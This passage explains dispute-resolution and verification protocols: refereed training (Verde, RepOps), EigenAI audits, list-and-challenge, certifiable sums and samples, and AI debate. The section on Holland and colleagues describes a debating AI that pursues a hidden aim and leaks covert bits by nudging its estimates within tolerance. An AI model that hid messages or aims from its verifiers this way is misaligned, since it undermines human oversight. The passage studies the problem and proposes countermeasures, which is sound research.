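A single training step is still too much for the referee to recompute, so the second stage searches within the step. The step consists of operators, such as matrix multiplications, arranged in a graph that shows which results feed into which. For each operator, the trainers hash a short description that includes its type, its connections, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash from the first stage is the root of a hash tree over these descriptions, so a trainer can't change its account between the two stages.

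The referee finds the first operator whose description differs and asks both trainers to reveal it. What happens next depends on the difference:

- If the trainers disagree about the type of operator or its connections, the referee looks at the network the client specified.
- If they disagree about an input that came from the starting checkpoint, the referee asks for a hash-tree proof that the input was there, which only an honest trainer can give. If the input came from an earlier operator, the referee reads the right hash from that operator's description, on which both trainers agree.
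- If they agree about everything except the output, the referee obtains the inputs and runs the operator.

Only a dispute about an output requires the referee to do any of the network's arithmetic. Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The largest operator in most language models is a matrix multiplication, which the referee can split into pieces that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory.

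If at least one trainer is honest, the referee always accepts its result and can prove that every trainer with a different result was wrong. If all of them are dishonest, the procedure still ends with a winner, and the client receives a wrong result with no evidence against the trainer who supplied it. Arun and colleagues therefore want a pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as they might if they all rented machines in the same data centre.

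### Numerical differences between honest runs

Two honest trainers can get different results from the same program because computers round their arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

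Neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split long sums among many threads, and different GPU models split them differently. Their results can differ in the last digits, which is enough to change the hash completely. The referee can't ignore small differences, because hashes don't show how far apart the underlying numbers are. A search would lead to the first operator where the rounding differed, and the referee would condemn an honest trainer for using a different GPU. In the theorem's terms, the trainer is honest but its record is not accurate.

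Arun and colleagues deal with this using a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the arithmetic. Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of many products. RepOps lets the GPU compute these numbers in any order, but it always adds the terms of each sum in the same sequence. It handles other common operations similarly, so honest trainers with different GPUs get results identical to the last bit.

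Fixing the order makes the GPU slower because it can't spread the work as freely. The table shows how much longer the programs took with RepOps than with standard software.

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
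| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two trainers using A100 GPUs on the one-billion-weight model therefore do about 3.3 times the work of one ordinary training run, or about 9.5 times on the older T4. Both are below the tenfold overhead that Arun and colleagues give as an upper limit. They estimate that cryptographically proving a single trainer's work correct would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself.

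The paper's detailed measurements show a slowdown for multiplying large matrices of about 35% on a T4 GPU and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090, although its introduction puts the figure below 30%. The tests used only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per trainer. Developers usually train large models with shorter number formats and on many GPUs, where the order of the arithmetic also depends on how the GPUs divide the work and combine their results. Arun and colleagues leave this to future work, so Verde's results do not show that two developers could settle a dispute over a frontier training run in this way.

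Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed another solution in 2024. The trainer does the arithmetic with more digits than needed, rounds the results, and records the rounding decisions that could have gone either way so that someone else can repeat them. According to Arun and colleagues, this slows training by only 20% to 40%, but a model with 1.5 billion weights produces 18 megabytes of rounding decisions at every step. The method also relies on the errors staying within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee.

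### EigenAI's audits and challenges

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) applies re-execution to individual answers from a language model. An operator runs the model, signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes both in encrypted form. The answer stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. Running a model once takes little computation compared with training it, so the verifiers rerun the whole request instead of searching for a disputed step.

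Anyone can ask for a light audit, in which a few randomly chosen verifiers repeat the request. These verifiers can't punish the operator, but a mismatch is grounds for a full challenge, in which a larger committee repeats the request and votes on whether its answer matches the published one byte for byte. If at least two thirds of the members vote that it does, the published answer stands. Otherwise, the operator loses a deposit.

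Light audits use random sampling to deter cheating. A party that cheats gains *G* if nobody challenges it and loses a deposit *S* if someone does, so cheating is profitable on average only if the probability of a challenge is below *G*/(*G* + *S*). With a deposit 99 times as large as the gain, that threshold is 1%. This assumes that a challenge to a false answer always succeeds.

EigenAI needs stronger assumptions than Verde for this to be true. Alves and colleagues point out that a single honest verifier can detect a false answer, but the rest of the committee can outvote that verifier. Under the two-thirds rule, slightly more than a third of the committee can also vote down a correct answer. The design therefore assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the deposits, which determine who sits on the committee.

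It also relies on trusted hardware. Requests can contain private data, so verifiers decrypt them only inside a sealed-off part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. If someone breaks into that part, the data may leak, and the proof of what the verifier ran is no longer reliable. Verde's referee needs only one honest trainer and the ability to recompute an operator, not a committee or special hardware.

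The two systems also handle rounding differently. EigenAI requires the operator and all the verifiers to use the same model of GPU and the same software versions. In 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs, every result matched exactly, and fixing the order of arithmetic made answers take only about 1.8% longer to produce. When Alves and colleagues compared an H100 with an older A100, none of the results matched. An auditor using EigenAI therefore needs the same model of GPU as the operator, whereas RepOps is slower but works across different models of GPU.

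During testing, even identical GPUs sometimes produced different results at first. The team traced some of the differences to faulty memory and dealt with them by turning on the GPUs' built-in error correction. An operator whose GPU has this fault could lose its deposit despite following every rule.

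## Claims about rates and totals

If one of two records is accurate, one check shows which. But parties often argue about numbers, such as whether violations exceeded a limit or how much a customer owes, and both records may contain mistakes. The auditor can still settle many of these disputes with one or two checks, as long as the party in the right can point to the deciding entry.

### Listing violations and challenging one

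Suppose the developer claims that at most 30 banned answers occurred, and the regulator denies it. The auditor can proceed as follows:

1. The regulator lists 31 different request numbers and asserts that each received a banned answer.
2. The developer names one of the 31 as false.
3. The auditor opens that sealed copy. If the answer is banned, the regulator wins. If it isn't, the developer wins.

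If 31 or more banned answers occurred, the regulator can list 31 real ones, and whichever the developer names will turn out to be banned. If 30 or fewer occurred, any list of 31 contains at least one false entry, and the developer names it. The auditor checks only the named entry, and the verdict has no chance of error. The list must not repeat a request number, which a computer can confirm without opening any copies.

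The audit relies mainly on the developer's right to name an entry, because random checks can easily miss a false one. Suppose only 30 banned answers occurred and the regulator pads its list with one permitted answer. An auditor who opens ten of the 31 copies at random finds the false entry only 32% of the time (10/31), and must open 30 to have at least a 95% chance of finding it.

Raising the limit makes the list longer but doesn't add checks. To refute the claim that the rate is below 1%, the regulator would have to list 10,000 requests, and the developer would still name just one to check. With only 40 banned answers in the quarter, at least 9,960 entries on that list would be false, so one random check would find a false entry at least 99.6% of the time, even without the developer's help. The developer's challenge matters most when only a few entries are false, because a random check would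 probably miss them.

The regulator needs only 31 correct entries to win, even if its record isn't accurate. If its gateway marked 41 exchanges and one mark was wrong, neither party's record would be accurate and the one-check theorem would not apply. The regulator could still win by leaving out the wrong mark. If it couldn't tell which mark was wrong and picked 31 of the 41 at random, it would include the wrong one 76% of the time, and a developer who spotted the error would win a dispute it should lose.

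One remedy is to let the regulator list all 41. The developer must then name 11 entries as false, because its claim is true only if at most 30 of the 41 are real. The auditor opens the named copies one by one and stops at the first banned answer. Since only one mark is wrong, this takes at most two checks. If the developer's claim were true, the auditor would have to open all 11 copies to confirm it, so allowing for mistakes in the list can add ten checks.

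The developer also needs to know which entry is false. If it kept a reliable tally of 30 but deleted the details, it would know that a list of 31 contained an error, but if only one entry were false, its chance of identifying that entry would be one in 31.

### Finding the error in a disputed total

Lists work well for counts, but the entries on a bill have different amounts. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman's work on refereed learning includes a method for totalling such entries, which they call certifiable sum. One party states the total for all the entries and for each half of them. The other party points to a half whose stated total is wrong, and the first party divides that half in the same way. They continue until one entry is left for the auditor to check.

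Suppose eight requests cost 3, 5, 2, 4, 6, 1, 7 and 2 cents, or 30 cents in total, but the developer bills 33. The developer has to split the 33 cents between the two halves of the list, and claims 14 for the first four requests and 19 for the last four. The customer knows that the last four cost 16, and disputes that half. The developer then splits the 19 cents into 7 for requests five and six and 12 for requests seven and eight. The customer disputes the last pair, and the developer claims 10 cents for request seven and 2 for request eight. The auditor checks request seven and finds that it cost 7 cents.

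The developer could have put the extra 3 cents elsewhere, but if a stated total is false, the stated total for at least one of its halves must also be false. If the bill had been correct and the customer had objected anyway, every stated figure would have been true and the final check would have confirmed the developer's figure. For 1,000,000 requests, the parties need 20 rounds.

This resembles the search through two hash trees, but the stated totals guide the search, so the parties don't have to build trees or hand over their records. When either party may be lying, Canetti and colleagues find the right total by running the procedure twice with the roles swapped, which takes two checks. Without an opponent's help, the auditor needed about 300 weighted draws just to detect that invalid charges made up more than 1% of a bill.

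### Which of two models makes fewer errors

Sometimes the parties dispute whose system makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the developer and the regulator each run an automatic filter that labels the quarter's answers as banned or permitted. The filters disagree on 300 answers, and the developer's is right on 180 of them and the regulator's on the other 120. Both filters also mislabel the same 40 answers. The developer's filter makes 160 mistakes (120 + 40) and the regulator's makes 220 (180 + 40).

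Answers that both filters label the same way can't show which filter is better, so the auditor should sample only from the 300 on which the filters disagree. The developer's filter is right on 60% of those, and about 70 random draws give a 95% chance that it is right on most of the answers drawn. An auditor who drew from all 1,000,000 answers would need about 233,000 draws to find 70 disputed ones.

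The auditor doesn't have to open 70 copies either. If the parties label any of them differently, one check shows whose labels to use for all 70, as in the one-check theorem. This requires one party to report honestly, even though neither filter is accurate.

Canetti and colleagues define the goal of such a protocol using the "loss" of a model, which in the simplest case is the share of inputs that it gets wrong. With probability at least 1 − β, and whatever a dishonest advocate does, the researcher must choose a model for which

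loss of the chosen model ≤ α × loss of the better model + η

Here α and η limit how much worse the chosen model may be than the better one. If the better model is wrong on 4% of inputs, the researcher may choose a model that is wrong on up to 5% when α = 1 and η = 1%, or up to 4.4% when α = 1.1 and η = 0.

The two kinds of slack differ most when errors are rare. In the filter example, an η of 1% would allow 10,000 extra mistakes, so the researcher could pick either filter. With α = 1.1 and η = 0, the chosen filter could make at most 176 mistakes, so the researcher would have to pick the developer's filter.

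Canetti and colleagues also give a reason to prefer α when the advocates compete to supply the better model. If the researcher can't detect differences in loss smaller than η, an advocate has no incentive to reduce its model's loss below η. If the researcher uses the ratio of the losses instead, the advocate still has an incentive to reduce it further.

### Drawing a fair sample from a set nobody can list

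A computer can easily list the 300 answers on which the two filters disagree. But a researcher comparing two models over all possible inputs often can't list every disagreement. With 200 yes-or-no features, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible inputs, and the models may differ on only a few of them. The researcher would have to ask the advocates for examples, and a dishonest advocate would choose examples that favour its own model.

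Canetti and colleagues solve this with a procedure called certifiable sample. It treats the inputs on which the models differ as segments of a line, placed end to end in an agreed order, each with a length equal to its probability. The researcher picks a random point on the line and asks both advocates which input lies there.

Suppose there are four such inputs, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the researcher picks the point 0.62. The first two inputs cover the line up to 0.5 and the third covers it up to 0.8, so the third is the right answer. An advocate who named the fourth would have to claim that the probabilities of the first three add up to less than 0.62. The researcher can test that claim with certifiable sum. Neither advocate can influence which input comes up, because the researcher picks the point.

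The full protocol then has four steps:

1. The researcher uses certifiable sum to find the total probability of the inputs on which the models differ. If it is zero, either model will do.
2. The researcher draws inputs from that set with certifiable sample.
3. Both advocates report the true outcome for each input drawn.
4. The researcher chooses the model with fewer errors on those inputs.

The same one-check rule settles any dispute between the advocates, whether it is about a true outcome, a model's prediction or the probability of an input. The researcher therefore makes at most one lookup in the whole protocol.

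This guarantees a factor of α = 1 + ε, with no additive slack, for any ε above zero. When ε is small, the number of inputs drawn is roughly proportional to 1/ε². With a 5% chance of error, the formula in the proof gives about 430 inputs for ε = 1 and about 21,000 for ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, the chosen model can have up to twice the loss of the better one. These numbers don't depend on how rare the errors are or how many possible inputs there are. However, the advocates have to find out the true outcomes, so in the protein example they would have to run thousands of experiments.

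If neither advocate is honest, one could win the researcher's trust by telling the truth in the first dispute, then lie. To prevent this, Canetti and colleagues suggest one more lookup at the end. The researcher asks the losing advocate which of the winner's answers was false and checks that one.

### When some errors are larger than others

Counting mistakes is not enough if their size matters. Suppose two models predict the cost of 100 requests. Model A is off by 1 cent every time, while model B is right on 99 requests and off by 1,000 cents on the other. Model B's average error is ten times as large, but a small random sample would probably miss the one request it got wrong.

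The researcher can instead draw requests in proportion to the gap between the two predictions. When the predictions are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. In this example, about nine draws in ten pick the request that model B got badly wrong. For each draw, the researcher calculates each model's share of their combined error, and then chooses the model with the smaller average share.

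Canetti and colleagues prove that this works with a factor of α = 3 + ε. If the better model's loss is *L* and the other's is more than (3 + ε)*L*, the average gap between their predictions is more than (2 + ε)*L*, because it is at least the difference between the two losses. The better model's average share of the error is at most *L* divided by that gap, so it is less than 1/(2 + ε), which is below half. The researcher's estimate of the share will also be below half if the sample is large enough.

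If the worse model's loss is only twice the better one's, the gap may be as small as *L*, and the bound on the share is 100%, which is uninformative. An advocate could therefore win with a model that has nearly three times its rival's loss, without violating the guarantee. That margin of error is large for a dispute over money, where certifiable sum can give each party's total exactly if the entries are available.

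### What the advocates pay and what the researcher must be able to do

The advocates may have to examine every possible input to find those on which the models differ, and each extra bit needed to describe an input doubles that work. Canetti and colleagues show that no general protocol with purely multiplicative slack can avoid this when the advocates can only run the models. If each model answers "yes" on one secret input and "no" on all others, an advocate can't tell the models apart without trying a large share of the inputs.

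Even having the models' code doesn't help in general, assuming that 3-SAT is as hard as computer scientists believe. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. From any such formula, one can build two models that answer "yes" only when their input makes the formula true. One model also requires the first variable to be true, and the other requires it to be false. If some assignment makes the formula true, the models differ, and a protocol that chose between them reliably would reveal this. Otherwise, the models are identical, and the protocol can only guess which one served as the ground truth.

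For logs, the amount of work is modest. The inputs are the log entries, and 20 bits are enough to number 1,000,000 of them, so work that is exponential in the number of bits means reading through the list. The work is also manageable for models that depend on only a few features of the input, if the advocates know which ones.

The researcher's access to information matters more. A researcher who sees true outcomes only for randomly drawn inputs needs on the order of 1/η samples even with two advocates, as explained in the previous section. Canetti and colleagues prove the same lower bound for a researcher who can look up any outcome but doesn't know how likely each input is.

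Suppose the developer and the regulator agree on which kinds of request the service answers badly, but not on how often customers send each kind. The regulator says one of these kinds makes up 0.004% of the traffic, and the developer says nobody sends it. Checking how the service answers such a request doesn't help, because both parties agree about that. An auditor who can only watch random requests arrive would need to see about 25,000 to expect one of that kind. With a trustworthy list of the quarter's traffic, the regulator could refute the developer by pointing to a single entry.

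### Relying on a single prover

When only one party is informed, the auditor has no opponent to point out errors and needs far more checks. Canetti and colleagues describe a single-prover protocol by Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff for judging a model to within η. The researcher finds the true outcomes of about 1/η random inputs and hides those inputs among about 1/η² others. The prover labels every input, and the researcher rejects the result if the prover mislabels any of the hidden test inputs.

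For η = 1%, a researcher with a single prover needs about 300 hidden tests to have a 95% chance of catching it if it mislabels 1% of the inputs, by the same arithmetic as for a single log. A researcher with two competing advocates needs one lookup. The difference is even larger for rare errors, because to get within a factor of 1 + ε with a single prover, the researcher would have to look up the true outcome for almost every possible input.

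A single prover can still help with other claims. Herman and Rothblum developed protocols that verify properties of a distribution when the verifier can only draw samples from it. However, Canetti and colleagues consider this far from judging how well a model performs.

Single-prover methods also have trouble when the truth source is a person's judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful theorems about single provers apply only to problems with a precise mathematical definition. One is the PCP theorem, which lets a verifier test a suitably encoded solution by reading only three randomly chosen bits. These theorems fail when the computation consults a "black box", which gives answers without revealing how it reached them. An expert who reads a sealed copy and decides whether an answer is banned is a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that competing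 provers can make efficient verification possible in these cases.

### Reading an encoded record at one point

Other protocols with competing provers are also guaranteed to use very few queries, but "query" means something different in each. In *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, Kol and Raz (2014) trace the field to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, whose model gives both provers unlimited computing power. Feige and Kilian later showed that one round of questions and answers is enough to decide any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These results limit the verifier's computing time and the number of rounds, but they let the verifier read the whole input.

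Kol and Raz study a verifier who knows what calculation to do but not the data. Two provers claim different results, and the verifier can read only one random point of an encoded version of the data.

The encoding treats the entries as values of a polynomial and evaluates that polynomial at many more points. With two entries, 3 and 5, at positions 0 and 1, the polynomial is the straight line 3 + 2*t*, which gives 7, 9 and 11 at positions 2, 3 and 4. If someone changes the first entry to 4, the line becomes 4 + *t* and the values become 6, 7 and 8. Two different lines meet at most once, so changing one entry changes the encoded data almost everywhere. Real encodings use polynomials with more variables but work the same way.

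The provers' answers reduce the dispute about the result, one layer of the calculation at a time, to a claim about the encoded data at a random point. The verifier then reads that point. The chance of error is 1/log₂(*s*), where *s* is the size of the calculation, or about 5% for a calculation with a million connections between its parts. With more rounds of questions, the provers have to send less text.

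One query here differs from one check because computing the encoded value requires reading every entry. That is easy for a log that is already on a computer, but for the sealed copies, an expert would first have to read all 1,000,000 answers.

### Counting human judgements

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how many times the verifier asks a person for a judgement. One AI model writes out every step of its reasoning, its opponent names a step it considers wrong, and the verifier checks that step. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the verifier needs the same number of judgements however long the reasoning is. A person could then give feedback on a contract written by an AI model after reading a small, fixed number of sentences.

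People don't always agree, so the debaters may have to predict how opinions divide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. One debater leaves out a study and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, the verifier asks a sample of people and compares the result with the debater's estimate.

The number of judgements now depends on a quantity *K*, which measures how much small changes in people's answers can affect the conclusion. If no answer's probability shifts by more than 0.1 percentage points, the conclusion's probability must shift by less than *K* times that. *K* is small for an average over many people, which changes little, and large for whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, which a single answer can change.

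The protocol needs a number of judgements proportional to *K*², which is constant if *K* is but can be very large. For *K* = 1, the formula in the paper requires about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. Even with that many, the honest debater is only guaranteed to win 60% of the time, so the verifier would have to repeat the debate about 70 times and take the majority verdict to raise that to 95%. The formula comes from a proof that doesn't try to keep the number of judgements low, and the team's computer-verified version of the theorem uses different constants.

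The guarantee also requires the honest debater to predict people's judgements accurately and find the faulty step in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this can fail if the debaters have unlimited computing power and argue about reasoning too long to write out. A dishonest debater may then quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take the honest one exponentially long to find. The developer who kept a tally but deleted the details has a similar problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when people judge some questions wrongly.

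### Counting the bits that a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller unit, the bits that a judge reads from the debate and from the underlying data. It defines the "debate query complexity" of a problem as the minimum number of bits the judge must read to always reach the right verdict.

The main protocol treats the calculation as a circuit of gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's stated output and its two inputs, which takes log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates.

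A circuit with 2²⁴ gates, or about 17 million, is large enough to count the banned answers among 1,000,000 and compare the total with 30. The judge would therefore read at most 27 bits, of which 24 give the disputed gate's number and at most two come from the sealed copies. If that gate is in the middle of the circuit, the judge doesn't need to open any copies, because the first debater has already stated both of its inputs as the outputs of other gates.

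No protocol can do much better. Each bit the judge reads can send them to one of two places next, so a judge who reads *q* bits can reach fewer than 2^*q* places in total. If any of *n* entries could affect the verdict, the judge must be able to reach them all, which takes at least log₂(*n*) bits. For 1,000,000 entries, the judge needs at least 20 bits, because with 19 some entries would be out of reach whatever the debaters said.

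The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also shows that every problem that efficient debate can solve needs only a number of bits proportional to log *n*. Letting the judge make random choices doesn't improve on this for the problems of most interest.

The table shows what each result would mean for the sealed copies in the running example.

| Protocol | What counts as a query | Number of queries | Cost in the running example |
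|---|---|---|---|
| List and challenge | Opening one sealed copy | 1 | Ten minutes of an expert's time |
| Refereed learning (Canetti and colleagues) | Looking up one outcome, prediction or probability | At most 1 | One copy at most |
| Encoded input (Kol and Raz) | Reading the encoded data at one random point | 1 | Someone must first read all 1,000,000 copies |
| Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Asking one person for one judgement | Constant if people agree, otherwise proportional to *K*² | A few judgements if experts agree, possibly millions if they don't |
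| Debate query complexity (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Reading one bit of the debate or data | Between 20 and 27 | Two copies at most |

### What else true statements can convey

All these protocols are designed to produce a correct verdict, but a party may also want something else from the audit. In the list-and-challenge protocol, the regulator has 40 real violations and needs to list only 31. It could choose the 31 most shocking answers, or as many as possible that involve one customer it wants to embarrass. Every entry would be true and the verdict would be right, but the auditor could get a distorted picture of the quarter.

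Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this freedom in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They distinguish a debater's task, which is to win, from a hidden aim it can pursue at the same time. Many arguments may win, so the debater can choose the one that best serves its hidden aim. It can do this without breaking any rule of the debate, by choosing which true claims to make and how to frame and order them.

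Holland and colleagues measure how much a debater can reveal about a fact unrelated to the question in dispute. They use the version of doubly-efficient debate in which debaters estimate how people would answer. The verifier has to allow for small errors in these estimates, and for *K* = 1 the protocol accepts differences of up to about 0.17 percentage points between a debater's estimate and the verifier's own. A debater could therefore raise its estimates slightly to signal "yes" or lower them slightly to signal "no" without losing. It would reveal very little with each estimate, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

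A list of violations can also carry a hidden message. A regulator can choose 31 entries from 40 in about 273 million ways, enough to encode 28 bits. If it can also choose their order, it can encode about 113 more bits. The auditor can fix the order by requiring the list to be sorted by request number. To prevent the regulator from encoding a message in its choice of entries, the auditor would have to dictate which violations it lists, but a regulator that doubts some of its marks needs to be free to leave them out.

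For debates, Holland and colleagues propose checking whether a debater's estimates keep deviating in the same direction over several rounds. This check adds work for the verifier and leaves debaters less room to keep nudging their estimates in one direction, but it doesn't guarantee that the debate reveals nothing else.

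## When neither record is accurate

The one-check theorem holds only if one of the records is correct on every entry. A log of a million requests is rarely that accurate, because clocks drift, servers drop messages and people mistype. If both records contain errors, checking one disputed entry settles only that entry.

### Clerical errors in an honest record

Suppose each entry also gives the date of the request. The regulator's gateway marked the 40 banned answers correctly but recorded the wrong date for 2,000 other requests. The records now differ on 2,040 entries. The developer is right about 2,000 of them, or 98%, even though its claim that no banned answer occurred is false.

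An auditor who opens 30 of the disputed copies at random has about a 55% chance of finding no banned answers. By the formula for the chance of missing every false entry in one record, the auditor needs about 150 checks, or 25 hours, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who instead counts which party is right more often will almost always rule for the developer.

Testing each record separately gives an even worse result. If the auditor rejects any log in which 300 random checks turn up an error, the regulator's log fails 45% of the time and the developer's fails 1.2% of the time.

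The auditor can avoid all this by comparing only what matters to the claim. The claim is that no banned answer occurred in the quarter, so a wrong date matters only if it moves a request into or out of the quarter. Only the 40 entries that the regulator marks and the developer doesn't could refute the claim, and checking any one of them refutes it.

### Trivial differences made on purpose

A developer that expects to lose the dispute has a reason to create harmless-looking differences between the records. For example, it could shift the recorded time of 100,000 requests by one second, and each shift could pass for a clock error. The records would then differ on about 100,000 entries, and 30 random checks would have only a 1.2% chance of finding a banned answer. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 7,200 checks.

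Whether this helps the developer depends on how the auditor decides. If the auditor favors whichever party is right more often, the shifted times hurt the developer, because its own entries are the false ones. To benefit, it would need disagreements in which its own entries are correct. For example, if it knew that the gateway misdated requests around midnight, it could schedule more traffic then, adding errors to the regulator's log.

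Differences in format can make accurate logs appear to conflict. If one log uses London time and the other New York time, a careless comparison treats every entry as disputed, and the sealed copies can't settle the dispute because both parties are right. The parties need to agree on fields, units and time zones before the quarter begins, and the auditor should convert both logs to the agreed format before comparing them.

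The regulator can fill the one field that matters with false entries by marking permitted answers as banned. The developer can't easily do the same, because it would be admitting to violations that never happened.

### Exaggerated records

Suppose the regulator marks the 40 banned answers and 360 permitted ones. The records then differ on 400 marks, all of them material, and checking one at random favours the developer 90% of the time.

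If each random check favours the party in the right with a probability *p* below one half, adding checks tends to make that party less likely to win the count. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) applies Hoeffding's bound, which limits how far the average of many independent checks is likely to stray from its expected value. Under this bound, a majority of *n* checks favours the party in the right with probability at most exp(−2*n*(½ − *p*)²). With *p* = 10% and 31 checks, the regulator's chance of winning the count is below 1 in 20,000. The count correctly shows that the developer is right about most of the disputed marks, but the dispute is about whether any banned answer occurred.

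If the regulator chooses the entry, the auditor needs only one check to decide whether any banned answer occurred. The regulator picks one of the 40 real violations and the expert confirms it, which refutes the claim that there were none, whatever the other 399 copies contain. If no banned answer had occurred, the expert would reject any entry the regulator chose. Neither record has to be accurate for this to work. For the claim "at most 30", the list-and-challenge protocol also works with inaccurate records, because the regulator can leave its false marks off the list.

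The regulator must know which of its marks are real. If an automated filter produced all 400 and nobody read the answers, a single pick succeeds only 10% of the time, and the regulator needs 28 picks for a 95% chance of at least one success. Its staff could instead read the 400 answers before the hearing, which would take them about 67 hours and use none of the auditor's time.

A regulator has more reason to exaggerate when the fine depends on the number of violations. Suppose the regulator lists *L* requests and the auditor opens one at random. If the answer is banned, the developer pays for all *L*, and if it is permitted, the developer pays nothing. With 40 real violations on the list, the developer pays for *L* × 40/*L* = 40 violations on average, so adding false ones gains the regulator nothing on average, and even a small penalty for a false entry makes it a loss. But a regulator that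 lists 400 requests still has a one in ten chance of making the developer pay for all of them. If the developer knows which entries are false, it should be allowed to choose the one the auditor opens, so that it can pick a false entry and pay nothing whenever the list is padded.

### Errors that both records share

The two records may also be wrong in the same places. This could happen if both parties bought their filter from the same supplier, or if the developer paid someone at the gateway to remove the marks. If neither log marks any of the 40 banned answers, the disagreement set is empty and the developer wins by default. An auditor who doubts the result has to sample as if there were only one log, which takes about 72,000 checks.

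Agreement between the logs is stronger evidence that they are accurate when their errors are independent. If each log independently misses 10% of banned answers, both miss 1% of them, or 0.4 of the 40 on average. If all the misses come from a component the logs share, both miss the same four.

Errors shared by both logs interfere more with checking a claimed count than with checking a claim that nothing happened. Suppose the filter both parties use misses 30 of the 40 banned answers, and the regulator's staff notice the other ten by hand. Checking one of those ten is still enough to refute "none occurred". To refute "at most 30", the auditor would have to find 21 of the 30 that neither log marks, as well as the ten, and would need to open about 800,000 copies for a 95% chance of finding them.

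A sample of 300 matching entries is still worth taking. It would almost certainly expose a supplier whose software garbles one entry in 50, though it would probably miss 40 banned answers among a million entries.

### Weighting by materiality and tolerating some errors

Drawing entries in proportion to their amounts helped to certify a total. Financial auditors call this monetary unit sampling. In a dispute, the auditor can weight each entry by the size of the difference between the two records. This is close to how Canetti and colleagues compare models whose errors vary in size.

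Suppose the two parties' bills differ by a tenth of a cent on each of 2,000 requests because of rounding, and by 50 cents on each of 40 requests that the developer overcharged. The rounding differences add up to $2 and the overcharges to $20. If every disputed request is equally likely to be drawn, a draw picks an overcharge 2% of the time. If the draw is weighted by the size of the difference, it picks one 91% of the time, and two such draws both miss the overcharges less than 1% of the time.

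Weighting doesn't help against exaggeration, because the regulator's 360 false marks have the same weight as the 40 real ones. A party could also plant a few false entries with very large differences, each of which would probably use up a check. But an auditor who checks one will catch that party in a large falsehood, so this is riskier for the party than making many one-second shifts.

Auditors also commonly accept a record if the share of false entries stays below a set limit. With a limit of 0.1%, the regulator's log fails because of its 2,000 wrong dates, while the developer's log passes with 40 hidden violations and could pass with up to 1,000. The auditor needs a separate limit for each field, perhaps 0.5% for dates and zero for marks.

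### Majorities and the "not decided" verdict

Sometimes the question really is whose record is right more often. Two firms may both keep slightly faulty logs, for instance, and need to pick one as the basis for future bills. For a majority of *n* random checks to pick the better record with 95% probability, Hoeffding's bound requires

*n* ≥ ln(20) / (2(*p* − ½)²)

where *p* is the share of disputed entries on which the better record is right. The bound is simple, but it asks for more checks than necessary, as a direct calculation shows.

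| Disputed entries on which the better record is right | Checks by Hoeffding's bound | Checks by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 3 |
| 70% | 38 | about 15 |
| 60% | 150 | about 70 |
| 55% | 600 | about 270 |
| 51% | about 15,000 | about 6,800 |

Halving the better record's margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of checks needed. The auditor doesn't know the margin in advance, so a fixed number of checks may be too small. Allowing a "not decided" verdict limits the harm. If the auditor makes 150 checks and names a winner only when one party is right on at least 90 of them, the chance of naming the worse record is at most 5%. But if the better record is right 60% of the time, the auditor names no winner nearly half the time.

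Under the same verdict, the auditor cannot clear the developer just because 30 random checks out of 2,040 found no violation. But a developer that benefits from delay would then have another reason to flood the comparison with immaterial differences, so the auditor still has to remove those first.

### Whether opposed interests can replace honesty

In real disputes, both parties want to win, and both may be untrustworthy. Canetti and colleagues argue in a footnote, without proof, that payments can take the place of honesty. A prover would earn a large reward if the researcher adopts its model or it exposes an inconsistency in its rival's answers, and would face harsh penalties for its own inconsistencies. Each prover would then do best by offering the best model it can and never giving an answer that its rival could prove inconsistent.

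When applied to records, such payments discourage only errors the rival can find. They don't help with a fault that neither party has noticed, or with banned answers that never passed through the regulator's gateway.

The parties may also share an interest in hiding a false entry. Suppose the developer would be fined $1 million for a false entry, and the official who runs the gateway would get a $10,000 bonus for exposing it. Both gain if the developer secretly pays the official $100,000 to keep quiet. Some bribe will benefit both whenever the fine exceeds the reward. Removing the temptation would mean giving the whole fine to the party that exposes the false entry, and regulators rarely pay their staff that way.

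In *Arbitration of two-party disputes under ignorance*, Kalai and Rosenthal (1978) study an idealized version of this problem, in which the arbitrator knows nothing about the dispute and the two parties know everything about it. They show that the arbitrator can check each party's report against the other's in a way that makes telling the truth a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing only its own report.

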